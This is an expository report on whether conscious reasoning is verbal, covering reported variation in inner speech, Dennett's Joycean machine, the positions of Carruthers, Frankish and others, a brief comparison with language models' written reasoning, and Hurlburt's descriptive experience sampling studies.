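# Variation in human inner speech as a test of whether conscious reasoning is verbal

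## Inner speech and the idea of reasoning as a stream of words

Inner speech is the experience of producing or hearing language in one's mind, as when someone rehearses a phone call before making it. Philosophers since Plato have likened thinking to silent talk, and some philosophers and psychologists now hold that conscious reasoning consists of such talk or depends on it. But people report very different amounts of inner speech, and some report almost none.

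Many people first learned of that difference in January 2020. On the 27th, a Twitter user posted that some people's thoughts are like sentences they hear, while others have abstract thoughts without words and must make an effort to verbalise them. The user added that most people do not know the other sort exists. Ryan Langdon, who had heard his own voice in his head all his life, asked classmates and friends about it and wrote a blog post on their answers. One friend described her thoughts as maps of concepts; another saw written words. On Instagram, 91 people told him that they had an internal monologue and 18 that they did not. CBS News soon covered the story in *Do You Have An Internal Monologue?*, and altacc's thread *Not everyone has an internal monologue* (2020) drew 875 comments on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Langdon's poll is not a sound basis for estimating how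 common inner speech is, because the respondents chose themselves and, as he half suspected, may have meant different things by the same words.

Staff at the technology site Gizmodo also compared their experiences, and their descriptions are more detailed than the poll. The article's writer heard words even while taking a credit card out of a wallet. A colleague, Victoria Song, described a web of associations in which the word "communism" brought up Marx, Lenin, the hammer and sickle and the McCarthy era all at once, each with its own feelings. To make a decision, she watched the options play out as wordless films and picked the one she liked. She could think in words if she tried, which slowed her down and put her other thoughts in order.

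Langdon wanted to know how people who report no inner speech read, or choose between two options. Their reports also bear on the theory that reasoning consists of silent sentences. Either these people do not reason, they have such sentences without noticing them, or the theory describes only one way of reasoning. Researchers later interviewed Langdon about sampled moments of his experience, and Johanne Nedergaard and Gary Lupyan proposed the term anendophasia for a lack of experienced inner speech.

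### Varieties of inner speech

The phrase "internal monologue", which circulated widely in 2020, covers several experiences that can occur separately. A person may silently say a sentence, with the sense of doing something, or may hear one in the mind as if listening to a recording. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt, who has spent decades sampling people's experience, uses "inner speaking" only for the first. "Inner speech" here covers both. The two are probably closely related. The philosopher Keith Frankish writes in *Technology and the Human Minds* (2021) that a person who talks silently most likely rehearses the action of saying the words, and the rehearsal generates a sensory representation of hearing them.

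Inner speech also ranges from full sentences to fragments. Vicente and Jorba (2018), in *How Far Does the User-Illusion Go?*, imagine a woman who reports having told herself "I wish I could be flying now to Hawaii". When a friend asks whether she really pronounced the "I", she realises that she did not, and that the sentence began with "Wish". If the friend then asked about pitch, or whether the wish sounded hopeful or desperate, she might have no answer. Such omissions make inner speech hard to count, because a person can leave out many words and still call the result a sentence.

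Vicente and Jorba use the example to separate two sides of an inner sentence, the imagined sound and the content. They think it is easier to be mistaken about the sound. Similarly, when people talk aloud, they usually know what they meant even if they misremember the words they used. Someone who reports the content of a thought correctly may therefore still be wrong about whether it came in words.

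Some inner speech is a monologue, like a running commentary, and some is a dialogue in which the same person asks and answers. Frankish notes that people use inner speech to question themselves ("Where did I leave the remote?"), talk themselves through a job ("That's the earth pin, so this must be the live"), prompt a failing memory, and encourage or scold themselves. In Plato's *Theaetetus*, Socrates describes thinking as a silent dialogue that the soul holds with itself about whatever it is considering.

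The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky gave the most influential account of how inner speech develops. He proposed that adults first talk a child through tasks the child cannot yet manage alone. The child then takes over this commentary and speaks it aloud to itself, and over time the talk becomes silent.

### Serial and parallel processing

The claim that reasoning is a stream of words is partly a claim that reasoning is serial. In serial processing, each step uses the result of the one before, whereas parallel processing runs many operations at once. A shopper at a checkout does both. To work out her change from £20 for items at £4.80 and £7.50, she has to add the prices to get £12.30 before she can subtract to get £7.70. Meanwhile she recognises the cashier, keeps her balance, follows the song on the radio and feels the weight of the bag, and none of these has to wait for the others.

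Serial processing is defined by the order of its steps, which need not be in words. The shopper might say the figures to herself, picture them in a column, or find that £12.30 simply occurs to her. A theory that links serial processing to language therefore needs a reason for doing so.

The brain works in parallel, with vast numbers of cells active at once, yet much of what is unique to humans looks serial. In *The brain as a Darwin Machine*, the neurobiologist William Calvin (1987) joked that humans should be called *Homo seriatim* rather than *Homo sapiens* because they are more consistently serial than wise.

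### Dennett's Joycean machine

In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett set out to explain how the brain, which works in parallel, produces a serial stream of thought. Self-talk is central to his explanation.

Dennett's account, summarised in *Précis of Consciousness Explained* (1993), starts from a brain made up of many specialised circuits. These circuits are part of our animal heritage and evolved for jobs such as ducking, recognising faces, throwing and picking berries. They all work at the same time, and there is no central place where their results come together. A brain like this can hold a piece of information and still fail to use it, because the circuit that holds it may have no connection to the circuit that needs it.

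Dennett then tells what he calls a deliberately oversimplified "Just So" story. Early humans have fallen into the habit of asking one another for information. One day, one of them gets stuck and asks for help when nobody is near enough to hear. The asker hears the question, which triggers the same helpful reply the asker would have given anyone else. The information has left by the mouth and come back through the ears, creating what Dennett calls a "virtual wire" between two parts of the brain that had no direct connection.

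Muttering would work as well as talking aloud to oneself, and eventually silent speech would work as well as muttering. Silent speech keeps the loop of self-stimulation but leaves out the mouth and ears, which contributed little, and it is private. Dennett uses its limitations in his argument because they resemble those of conscious thought. Silent speech is slow because it uses large parts of the nervous system that evolved for audible speech. It keeps to one topic at a time, as conversation does, and at first it can express only what the speaker could have said to someone else.

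The trick does not require words. In a companion story, one of these ancestors idly scratches two parallel lines on the floor of a cave. The lines look like the banks of a river the ancestor must cross that day, which reminds it to take a rope. Drawing could move inward, as talking did, and become mental diagrams.

In Dennett's account, individuals first stumble on this habit, and culture then turns it into a general feature of human minds. Children learn ways of talking to themselves through imitation, reward and correction, and later through explicit instruction. A novice who keeps hearing "Tell me what you are doing" gets used to making the same request of himself. Dennett suspects that writing and diagrams matter as well, because they hold what memory cannot (few people can add two ten-digit numbers in their heads). He allows that people in societies without writing may think in a significantly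 different way. He also remarks in passing that some people are better than others at stimulating their own thinking, and that some never learn the tricks.

Dennett compares the combined effect of these habits to a virtual machine, a computing term for a machine created by a program rather than by special wiring. A laptop becomes a typewriter when its owner opens a word processor and a ledger when she opens a spreadsheet, because each program changes the rules that govern the activity of the same circuits. Programmers had long used this idea to imitate parallel machines on ordinary serial computers, by calculating the state of one unit at a time and storing each result until the whole layer was ready. In Dennett's account, the reverse happens in the brain. Its hardware is parallel, and learned habits make it behave, inefficiently, something like a serial computer, in which instructions go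 one by one through a small workspace.

"Joycean machine" is Dennett's name for the serial, largely verbal stream that culture and self-talk set up on the brain's parallel hardware. The name comes from James Joyce, whose novels depict such streams. Dennett calls it a machine because it has a regular pattern of serial chaining, in which one thing and then another happens in roughly the same place. Talking to oneself is his main example of the habits that keep the chain going.

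Dennett admits that the comparison with software is loose. Practice installs the program by altering the strengths of very many connections between neurons, and two people who share a habit of mind need not share any pattern of connections. The *Précis* attributes the seriality to one coalition of specialists succeeding another, rather than to hard-wiring.

Dennett thinks the machine mainly helps the brain settle what to think about next. He borrows Plato's image of a man who owns every bird in an aviary but still has to catch the one he wants. Self-talk improves his chances. It also helps with memory. Dennett quotes the political scientist Howard Margolis, who observed that people can seldom hold their attention on a problem for more than some tens of seconds. They mull for a while, describe to themselves what the mulling seems to have produced, and rehearse the description until they can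 remember it, so in Margolis's account they do much of the thinking before they put it into words.

Frankish develops this division of labour with the example of long division on paper. The pupil writes one figure after another, following a procedure taught at school. When the procedure calls for seven minus two, five comes to mind without any reasoning, produced by fast, automatic processes that nobody observes in themselves. The written procedure breaks a problem too big for those processes into pieces they can handle. Frankish thinks deliberate reasoning in general works like this, with silent sentences and mental images in place of written figures. In his view, it is serial because the sentences and images are things a person does, and a person can perform only one such action at a time.

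Dennett's story about the first self-questioner is speculation, and no fossil could confirm it. It shows how the habit of asking oneself questions could have arisen, but finding out whether living people reason this way requires evidence about them.

Dennett kept to this broad picture for the rest of his career. According to Vicente and Jorba, *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017) describes language as an app, or a set of apps, that the brain downloads, and the inner voice as part of its user interface. Dragging a folder across a screen moves nothing inside the computer, and Dennett thinks that listening to the inner voice likewise reveals little about how the brain works. Vicente and Jorba reply that a simplified display can still be right about content, so we may be able to tell from the inner voice which thought we are having, even if we can't tell how the brain represents it.

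Other philosophers have asked whether the stream guides behaviour. Ismael (2006), in *Saving the Baby*, uses "Joycean machine" a little differently, for the apparatus that composes a person's running autobiography, and takes Dennett to hold that this narrative has no part in guiding behaviour. Ismael disagrees, and compares the narrative to a map in the main cabin of a ship. Instruments feed readings to the map, which gives a simplified picture of the ship's situation. The map also steers the ship, because the ship's position on it determines a course that the crew carry out.

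### The written reasoning of language models

A language model generates text piece by piece, predicting each time what should come next. Many current models write out their working before they answer, and this text is called the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. Given the sum from the checkout, a model might write that the items come to £12.30, then that £20 less £12.30 leaves £7.70, and only then state the change. Each piece of text joins the input from which the model computes the next piece, so later steps can use earlier results. Within each step, the network carries out an enormous number of operations in parallel. This resembles the arrangement Dennett describes, in which a serial stream of words runs on parallel hardware and feeds back into it. The text also often sounds like a person thinking aloud, with plans, doubts and second thoughts in the first person, and it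 comes before the answer, where a person would deliberate silently. People therefore readily take it for the model's inner speech and read it to find out how the model reached its answer.

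## Three versions of the claim and what would refute each

Reading a language model's working as inner speech makes most sense if human reasoning is a silent stream of words. That idea combines three claims. Suppose the shopper at the checkout says "twelve thirty" to herself and then "seven seventy". The identity claim is that a conscious chain of reasoning consists of inner speech, so those silent words are her reasoning. The dependence claim is that conscious reasoning in several steps needs language while it happens, so she could have muttered the figures or written them on her hand, but she needed words of some kind. The origin claim is that language and self-talk built her capacity for serial reasoning, though she may now be able to reason without words.

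If the identity claim is true, so is the dependence claim, because inner speech is a use of language. The dependence claim could be true without the identity claim, since a person can also reason in writing. The origin claim could be true even if the other two were false, because people might need language to learn to reason but not to reason afterwards.

People often offer evidence for one of these claims as if it supported another. The philosopher Peter Carruthers objects to this in *The cognitive functions of language* (2002). He writes that nobody could acquire the concept of an electron or of DNA without language, but that this does not show that a physicist uses language when thinking about electrons. Lupyan and Bergen similarly distinguish two timescales. Over years, learning a language changes a person's concepts and brings them closer to those of other speakers. From moment to moment,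 words help people categorise things by highlighting the features that matter for a task.

### The identity claim

Carruthers defended a version of the identity claim in *The involvement of language in conscious thinking* (1996). He observed that much conscious thinking seems to take place in a natural language such as English, and argued that the best explanation is that it does. He also held that a thought is conscious only if the thinker can then think about it without having to interpret herself. A silent sentence meets this condition because short-term memory holds it for a moment. Someone who has just thought "The world is getting warmer" can then think "That thought may have been too hasty".

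Carruthers did not count every sentence in the head as a thought. A person can silently repeat a French sentence without understanding it, or imagine someone squeaking "Grass is purple" without believing it. To be a judgement, a sentence must also play the role of one, for example by answering a question or leaving a lasting belief. Carruthers admitted that he did not know what gives a sentence this role, and he doubted that introspection always reveals whether a sentence has it.

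His claim covered "much" but not all conscious propositional thinking, meaning thought whose content a sentence could state. It did not cover picturing how a sofa might fit through a door.

By 2002 Carruthers had come to think that language had a more basic job, which was to combine the results of specialised systems, or modules. He assumed that the mind has such modules for number, physical objects, other people's minds and so on. One of his examples was an experiment in which Ken Cheng let rats find food in a rectangular box, disoriented them and put them back with the food hidden. The rats searched equally often in the correct corner and the one that matched it in shape, although colours, patterns or smells distinguished the two. They could use such cues in other tasks, but here they failed to combine them with the shape of the box. Carruthers cited later experiments with human adults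 as strong evidence that people need language to combine the two kinds of information. In his account, the sentences that do this often have no imagined sound and remain unconscious, and inner speech is the part of the process that becomes conscious.

Later still, Carruthers gave up the idea that thoughts are ever conscious. In *There Is No Such Thing as Conscious Thought*, an interview with Ayan, he accepted that inner speech and mental images are conscious, but said that judgements, decisions and intentions never are. People work out what they have judged or decided by interpreting the words and images, so quickly that they seem to know it directly. On this view, a silent sentence can express a judgement but cannot be one, which contradicts his 1996 position. Even so, he told Ayan that conscious reflection affects behaviour, and *On central cognition* (2014) argues that thinking and reasoning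 depend on sensory images of various sorts.

Keith Frankish has stayed closer to the identity claim. In *Language, consciousness, and cross-modular thought* (2002), a reply to Carruthers, he argued that conscious propositional thinking occurs only in inner speech, and that thinking which combines the results of different modules probably does too. He saw no good evidence that people combine these results unconsciously. They can drive or walk down a busy street without thinking about it, but these are routine tasks, and he thought anything that calls for creativity soon prompts conscious thought. He also argued that because the language system already has a loop that carries silent speech back to the processes that understand speech, there would have been little advantage in evolving another for sentences without sound.

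Frankish counts silent sentences as thinking because they change what happens next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inner Speech* (2023) gives his example of someone deciding whether to go to a party with colleagues. She asks herself, "What will it be like?" The question sets off automatic processes, which recall earlier parties and predict that an annoying colleague called Henry will be there. She tells herself "Henry will probably be there", which prompts her to consider how much effort he would be, and she ends with "I can't face that; I won't go". Frankish thinks she would not have reached the decision in this way without the sentences, so they are part of the thinking. He adds that some silent sentences are commitments. Someone who says inwardly "I will go to the gym today" takes on an obligation to herself, as she would to a friend if she said it aloud.

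The example supports a weaker conclusion than the identity claim. It shows how sentences could form part of a chain of reasoning, while the remembering, predicting and weighing happen between them. A picture of Henry at the buffet might also have worked as well as the sentence about him.

A wordless chain of conscious reasoning would count against the identity claim. Bernués and Jorba (2025) describe a possible example in *Bermúdez's view on inner speech*. A woman sees from the street that the light is on in her flat, which surprises her because her partner should be teaching. She recalls a newspaper front page announcing a city holiday, then her partner mentioning that schools finish early on such days. She concludes that her partner is home. Each step uses an earlier one, and none obviously has to be a silent sentence.

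Bernués and Jorba's case is hypothetical, and they accept that it might not persuade an opponent. In a real case, the steps themselves would have to be conscious, or a defender could say that the reasoning was unconscious and only its result came to mind. The person would also have to be right that there were no words. Even then, a single case would refute only the claim that all conscious reasoning is inner speech. Carruthers claims that much of it is, and such cases would have to be common to refute that.

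### The dependence claim

The main argument for the dependence claim is that people can keep very little in mind at once. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Wade Munroe makes the argument with mental arithmetic. Someone who has to carry a six silently repeats "six" until it is needed. Munroe relies on a theory in which this kind of memory stores only the sound, so the person must interpret the sound as the number before continuing. He concludes that the word is essential to the reasoning, and he thinks the same is true of many chains of reasoning that use an intermediate result. The argument depends on that theory of memory. It also requires either a reason why a pictured "6" could not serve the same purpose or a decision to count written numerals as language.

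Andy Clark, a philosopher known for arguing that tools can extend the mind, holds a more moderate view. His *Magic words* (1998) compares words with sextants, compasses, maps and slide rules, all of which carry out or ease some computation. As Carruthers explains this view, any single thought could occur without a sentence, but some long stretches of reasoning include language as a working part. For instance, writing an idea down lets the writer re-examine it later.

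Wheeler notes that Clark also uses the example of a pair of scissors, which let people do more than their hands could alone. On this view, language adds to the brain's older ways of representing things without changing their basic types. In *Material Symbols* (2006), Clark looked for an alternative to the familiar positions that the brain translates words into an inner code and that people somehow think in English. In another paper that year, Clark wrote that hearing or rehearsing words activates other mental resources, but that the words also contribute something themselves. None of this requires the words to be silent, and Clark's account implies that a person without inner speech could use a notebook instead.

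José Luis Bermúdez applies the dependence claim to one kind of thinking, conscious thought about one's own thoughts. As Bernués and Jorba explain his argument, to ask whether one belief supports another, a person has to hold both in mind in a form that shows their logical structure. Bermúdez thinks only sentences can show that structure in conscious thought. He expects people to say the sentences silently in most cases, but he accepts that a person might picture them in writing or read them off a page.

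Bernués and Jorba cite research on young children against Bermúdez. In one study, children aged two and a half to four and a half took a memory test and, after each answer, pointed to a picture of a confident or a doubtful character to show how sure they were. They could also ask for a clue when they thought they needed one. Inner speech is thought to develop at six or seven, so Bernués and Jorba conclude that these children were consciously thinking about their own thinking without inner speech. As they acknowledge, the children might have talked aloud, so the study is better evidence against a need for inner speech than against a need for language. Feeling unsure of an answer is also simpler than seeing that one belief follows from another, which is the sort of thinking Bermúdez had in mind.

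Christopher Gauker makes the broadest claim of this group. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that all conceptual thought occurs in inner speech, by which he means words and phrases that occur as soundless events in the brain. He thinks the voice people seem to hear is a separate image that represents those events and misrepresents them as audible. This report uses "inner speech" to mean an experience, so in its terms Gauker holds a dependence claim rather than an identity claim. In his view, a person could go for years without hearing an inner voice and still think in English.

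A person who reasons well, consciously and in several steps, without using any language would refute the dependence claim. The absence of a felt voice is not enough, because the person may be talking aloud, writing, reading or, if Gauker is right, using words that have no sound. People whose language is damaged or temporarily occupied are better candidates. Researchers have studied people with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, and have used verbal interference, in which a task such as repeating a word occupies the speech system.

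### The origin claim

Dennett's story of the early human who asked a question with nobody in earshot is a version of the origin claim. Carruthers reads him as making the stronger claim that language is the medium of all human conceptual thought. Some of what Dennett wrote suggests this reading, but the ancestors in his account also think with drawings. According to Vicente and Jorba, he granted in 2017 that there can be "bare meanings", thoughts without words, and asked whether people could have them without the mental discipline they acquire by learning their mother tongue. Someone who thinks without words today would not count against his view, provided that she once learned to talk.

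Dennett gives language this role because it lets people represent their own reasons. He distinguishes creatures that can test an action by imagining its consequences from creatures that can also think about why they act. Imagining consequences comes first and needs no language. Self-talk adds the ability to ask whether a plan is good and to think about one's own thoughts about food or shelter.

Frankish also accepts a version of the origin claim. In *Evolving the Linguistic Mind* (2010), he proposed that the linguistic level of the mind arose when early humans learned to talk to themselves, and that they regulated this talk with skills they had developed for arguing in public.

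Carruthers cites work in the tradition of Vygotsky that found that children talk to themselves more when a task is harder, and that those who talk most tend to solve more problems. This fits the origin claim, but children who are good at solving problems might also be more talkative.

Serial reasoning that developed without language would count against the claim. Carruthers thinks apes and early humans provide examples. A low-ranking male chimpanzee may spend months building an alliance with the second-ranking male until together they can oust the leader. Early toolmakers had to keep the shape they wanted in mind and plan two or more strikes ahead while working stone that did not always break as expected.

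Neither example settles the matter. An alliance could grow from many small choices without a plan. The toolmakers are a stronger case because the order of the strikes mattered, but Carruthers has to assume that they had no language, and stone tools can't show whether they did. Dennett could also accept that they imagined the result of each blow, because his theory allows such imagination before language. The evidence against him in particular would be a creature without language that examined its own reasons, and it is hard to see what trace of this it could leave.

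### Language as a means of communication

Many cognitive scientists reject both the identity claim and the dependence claim. They hold what Carruthers calls the communicative conception of language, in which language carries thoughts into and out of the mind but the thinking happens in some other form. Inner speech is then mostly a by-product, though it may help a little with memory. Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson defended a view of this kind in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024), using evidence from aphasia and brain imaging.

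Carruthers thinks some of his colleagues reached this position by a faulty argument. They argue that language is a separate system for input and output, so it cannot take part in reasoning. But vision is also a separate input system, and people reason with visual images. When asked what shape the capital letter A encloses, most people picture the letter and see a triangle. Language could be available for reasoning in the same way. This reply removes one reason for the communicative conception, but it gives no evidence that people do reason with silent sentences.

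Supporters of the communicative conception can accept much of the origin claim. People learn most of what they know from others, through language, and Carruthers thinks everyone should agree on this. But supporters of the conception need not accept Dennett's further idea that self-talk gave the brain a new, serial way of working.

In *The activity view of inner speech* (2015), Martínez-Manrique and Vicente argue instead that inner speech is an activity, like talking aloud, with no special function in thinking. They say people use it for whatever they use outer speech for. On this account, there is no single task that someone without inner speech must be failing to do.

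### Whether people know what they are thinking

To test the identity claim, researchers must rely on people's reports of their own thoughts, and Dennett doubted that people know much about their own thinking. Vicente and Jorba quote his remark that our access to it, especially to its causes, is "really no better than our access to our digestive processes". Dennett and Carruthers both hold that people interpret their own inner speech much as they interpret other people's talk. Someone who silently says "the seminar!" easily understands it as a reminder, because she already had a particular seminar in mind.

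Vicente and Jorba think this makes self-knowledge too indirect, and base their objection on how people produce speech. A speaker first forms an intention to express something, then gives it meaning and grammar, then sound, and finally sends commands to the muscles. In silent speech, the brain stops the commands at the last moment, but it has already predicted what the words would sound like. Many researchers think this prediction is the inner voice. Vicente and Jorba add that the brain seems to predict the meaning too. Speakers who pick a word with the wrong meaning can correct it in about 300 milliseconds, too fast for them to have heard the mistake. If the predicted meaning becomes conscious along with the predicted sound, people know what their silent words mean without interpreting them.

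The speed of these corrections shows that the brain can check meaning before any sound comes back. It does not show that the speaker is conscious of the predicted meaning, and Vicente and Jorba say only that the speaker may be. Carruthers could accept the production model and still hold that only the sound is conscious. This disagreement matters less than it might seem for collecting reports, because both accounts imply that people usually get the content of their inner speech right.

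Vicente and Jorba are less convincing when they extend the point to what philosophers call the force of a thought, which is whether it is a judgement, a wish, a decision or something else. A person can know exactly what "I will go to the gym today" means and still be wrong about whether she has decided to go. Carruthers told Ayan that people readily make up facts and memories without realising it, and evidence of that kind seems to give people reason to be less confident about their own decisions.

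Dennett's remark was also largely about causes, which the criticism does not address. The woman in Frankish's example may know that "I can't face that" went through her mind, and know what it meant, without knowing whether it led her to stay at home or only expressed a choice she had already made. The identity claim is true of her only if the sentence was part of her reasoning. Her report can therefore be poor evidence of how she made her decision, even if it is good evidence of what she thought.

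The production model may also explain unsymbolized thinking, the experience of a definite thought with no words, images or other symbols present. Vicente and Jorba suggest that it occurs when the brain stops a silent sentence earlier, before the sentence has a sound. Such a thought would still have the structure of a sentence in the thinker's own language. A chain of these thoughts would count against the identity claim, since the person would experience no words, but not against the dependence claim, since the language system would have shaped every step.

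### Serial without words, and words without series

Reasoning could be serial, verbal, both or neither, but many writers treat the two properties as if they came together. Carruthers describes a popular theory of reasoning in which fast, automatic systems work alongside a slow, serial and conscious one. Some of its supporters add that the slow system uses language. That claim needs separate evidence, since the shopper could do her sum in order without using words.

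| | In words | Not in words |
|---|---|---|
| **Serial** | Deciding about a party by silently asking and answering questions | Planning several strikes on a stone by picturing the result of each |
| **Not serial** | A solution that comes to mind as a complete sentence, some time after one has stopped working on the problem | Driving a familiar road with one's mind elsewhere |

Frankish uses the term "eureka thoughts" for solutions that arrive as sentences. He suggests that the speech system combines the results of several modules, that most of its output is nonsense, and that people remember the rare sentence that turns out to be useful. The words follow the order of English grammar, and nobody has reasoned from the first word to the last. Similarly, someone repeating a phone number goes through the digits in a fixed order, though no digit depends on the one before.

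Serial reasoning without words is easy to describe in a machine, such as Ismael's ship that steers by a map. The ship's computer compares routes to the destination, picks a course, and starts again from the new position once the ship has moved. Each stage needs the result of the last, and the computer could do all the comparing on the map. Ismael thinks the maps people steer by are at least partly in language, so the example shows that wordless serial reasoning is possible but does not describe human thought.

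Evidence of wordless reasoning would therefore not count against the idea that conscious thought takes one step at a time, nor would evidence for that idea show that the steps are words.

### What people with little inner speech can test

Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024), in *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice*, point out that theories of what inner speech is for have often assumed that everyone has it. They name Bermúdez, Carruthers, Clark, Frankish and Gauker among those who hold that language makes up at least some kinds of thought. These philosophers' views have different implications for a person without an inner voice. Frankish's 2002 position implies that she has no conscious propositional thinking, whereas Gauker's implies nothing about how she thinks, because inner speech in his sense is not something heard, and she could have it without an inner voice.

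Someone who has no inner speech and still reasons consciously from step to step would refute the identity claim, because her reasoning could not consist of inner speech. Someone who has only a little inner speech is a harder case, because she might have it exactly when she reasons. A low daily average or questionnaire score would not rule that out, so researchers would need to know what she experienced while she was reasoning.

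The same people provide only a partial test of the dependence claim, because they speak, read and write like anyone else and can talk through a problem aloud or make notes. If they reason as well as other people, then reasoning does not require silent speech, which contradicts the view that holding a result in mind requires a silent word. That result would be compatible with Clark's view, and with Bermúdez's if the people tested had the sentences in front of them on paper. If they do worse on some task, the difference may show that inner speech helps with that task, but it would not show that inner speech is necessary for it.

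Adults with little inner speech provide very little evidence about the origin claim. They generally learned to talk as children, and other people talked them through tasks they could not yet manage. They may also have talked to themselves aloud at the age of four and forgotten it. Childhood records showing that some of them never talked to themselves, aloud or silently, would count against the idea that self-talk builds serial reasoning. But learning a language might still have built it in some other way. Researchers would have to study minds that developed without language to find out.

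## Sampling inner speech at random moments

Testing the identity claim requires examining particular moments of a person's experience. Russell Hurlburt has studied such moments since the mid-1970s. In his method, descriptive experience sampling (DES), a beeper sounds at random moments, and trained interviewers help the person describe what she was experiencing just before each beep.

The beeper is a response to an old complaint about introspection. William James compared observing one's own thoughts to trying to turn up a gas lamp quickly enough to see what the darkness looks like. John Stuart Mill suggested avoiding this problem by examining a thought from memory a moment after having it. Hurlburt, Heavey and Kelsey (2013), in *Toward a Phenomenology of Inner Speaking*, present DES as a modern version of Mill's idea. Participants do not know when the next beep will come, so they have little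 reason to watch their thoughts beforehand. Hurlburt calls such undisturbed experience "pristine", comparing it to a forest before loggers and tourists arrive. He still uses the word, as in the title of his 2026 handbook chapter, *100 things to know about pristine inner experience*.

### The beeper and the interview

In Krumm and Hurlburt's (2021) *A complete, unabridged, "pre-registered" descriptive experience sampling investigation*, the participant wears a beeper with an earphone while she goes about her day. It sounds at random intervals of up to an hour, averaging 30 minutes. When she hears it, she attends to whatever was in her experience an instant earlier and jots down notes. She stops after six beeps, which takes about three hours. Within 24 hours, she spends about an hour going through her samples with the interviewers.

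The interviewers first ask what, if anything, the participant was experiencing at the moment of the beep, and they accept "nothing" as an answer. The science writer Phil Jaekl, who collected 54 samples and was interviewed nine times, recalls in *I Didn't Know My Mind Was So Strange Until I Started Listening* (Nautilus, 2022) that at first he often couldn't come up with an answer. Hurlburt told him there was no reason a person had to be experiencing anything.

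Participants repeat the cycle of sampling and interview on 4 to 10 days, according to *Pristine Inner Experience and Descriptive Experience Sampling* (Lapping-Carr and Heavey, 2017). The repetition trains participants, who on the first day tend to describe what happened before or after the beep, or how they think in general. The interviewers therefore normally discard that day's samples. They don't explain the categories in advance, because Hurlburt thinks that someone who has just heard about inner speech may go looking for it. After each interview, the interviewers write up every sample, compare their versions and record any disagreement.

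The participant and the interviewer also have to set aside what they expect to find, which Hurlburt calls bracketing presuppositions. Random beeps help because neither person can choose a favourite example. Interviewers also avoid saying that they are looking for a particular kind of experience. By 2013, no DES study had set out specifically to study inner speaking, because Hurlburt and his colleagues thought that announcing that interest would lead participants to report more of it.

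### "I was saying to myself"

Interviewers need this caution partly because people use the same words for different experiences. Hurlburt and Heavey (2015), in *Investigating Pristine Inner Experience*, give the example of three women who each begin a report with "I was thinking". Alice means that she was silently saying something in her own voice. Betty means that she was seeing a picture. Carol means that she had a sensation in her heart or stomach, with no awareness of any thought. The psychologist B. F. Skinner attributed such differences to how children learn words. A parent can teach a child the word "blue" by pointing at blue things and correcting mistakes, but cannot point at anything in the child's mind. People therefore grow up without finding out whether they use "thinking" as others do.

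The phrase "talking to myself" causes the same trouble. Hurlburt and colleagues reconstruct the opening of a typical first interview, in which a participant reports saying to herself that she should start making dinner. The interviewer asks what she means by "saying to myself". She answers that it was five o'clock and she was hungry, which explains why she had the thought but does not describe it. When the interviewer asks again what was in her experience, she says she was "thinking" that she should make dinner. The interviewer asks whether saying and thinking are the same thing here, adding that either would be fine. She replies, "Ummm, I guess I was saying it to myself." The interviewer then asks whether there were words or a tone of voice, and she says she doesn't remember the words.

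At this point the interviewer still knows almost nothing about her experience. There may have been no words, or she may have forgotten them. The interviewer does not try to decide which, and tells her that few people are good at this on the first day. The interviewer also asks her to write down any words if something similar happens at tomorrow's beep.

Hurlburt told Jaekl that participants usually arrive believing they talk to themselves all the time, but conclude that they were not really doing so when they find, beep after beep, that they cannot say what the words were.

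### What inner speaking is like

Other participants answer the same questions easily. Angela had just noticed a Thai restaurant while driving and was silently saying "Thai food!" in an enthusiastic tone. Ellen, watching a police programme, was inwardly yelling "Turn those sirens OFF!!" Hurlburt and colleagues found that people who speak inwardly usually do so in their own voice, with its normal rhythm and expression, and mostly in complete sentences. It feels to them just like talking aloud, except that they know it is silent.

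Some participants hear a voice instead. One of them, Joline, was putting on eyeliner when she heard her own voice warn her not to poke herself in the eye, but she had no sense of producing the words. DES figures for inner speaking exclude this inner hearing, though Hurlburt and colleagues have the impression that it is much less common.

Many of these examples have little to do with reasoning. Angela did not need the words "Thai food!" to work anything out, and Hurlburt and colleagues think such remarks accompany a thought already in focus. Other samples look more like the silent question and answer that Frankish describes. In a restaurant, a man called Benjamin inwardly asked why he was drawing his own attention to a woman, heard his own voice reply that she was pretty, and inwardly said "Uh huh" in disbelief.

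Some reports also bear on whether inner speech is serial. Jaekl was outside a bank, silently rehearsing a bicycle lock combination and, at the same time, debating whether to wear the clunky beeper inside. Andrea, a nursing student, was telling a classmate aloud how to draw blood from a finger while inwardly saying a different sentence on the subject. If people can produce two streams of speech at once, Frankish is wrong that they can perform only one such action at a time.

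I would be unwise, however, to treat reports of timing as exact.

A participant named Willis slammed a book shut while inwardly saying "What a jerk! I hope I never see that idiot again!" He experienced the sentences as spoken at a normal pace, yet all of them fit into the time the book took to close. Because this is physically impossible, the order and speed of events in experience can differ from those of the underlying processes. Two streams that a person experiences as simultaneous might therefore alternate.

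### Thirty students

The best DES evidence on how much people differ comes from a 2008 study by Heavey and Hurlburt. They gave 407 students at a large American university a questionnaire about psychological symptoms, divided them into ten bands by score, and picked three students at random from each band. These 30 students each sampled their experience on three days, and the analysis used about ten samples from each.

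Five kinds of experience were common: inner speaking, inner seeing (mental images), feelings, attention to a sensation such as the blueness of a phone case, and unsymbolized thinking. According to Lapping-Carr and Heavey, each occurs in about a quarter of sampled moments. A moment can include several of them or none. Inner speaking occurred in 26% of the students' samples. Questionnaires suggest a much higher rate, and the psychologist Bernard Baars claimed that people "talk to themselves every moment of the waking day".

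The share of samples with inner speaking ranged from 0% to 75% across the 30 students, and five students had none. In a second study (Mihelic, 2010), six of 21 people had none. At the other extreme, a participant called Fayth was speaking inwardly at 17 of 18 beeps.

With only ten samples each, some students would show no inner speech by chance. If all 30 had inner speech in 25% of moments, each would have about a 5.6% chance (0.75¹⁰) of showing none in ten samples. On average, about 1.7 of the 30 would show none, despite having inner speech as often as the others. Heavey and Hurlburt found five students with none, and chance alone would produce five or more only about 2.5% of the time.

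So the students probably did differ, but one or two of the five may have had ordinary amounts of inner speech. The calculation also treats every beep as independent, but several beeps in one afternoon can fall during the same activity, which makes a run of zeros more likely. Fayth's score is harder to attribute to chance, because someone with a true rate of 25% would reach 17 out of 18 less than once in a billion attempts.

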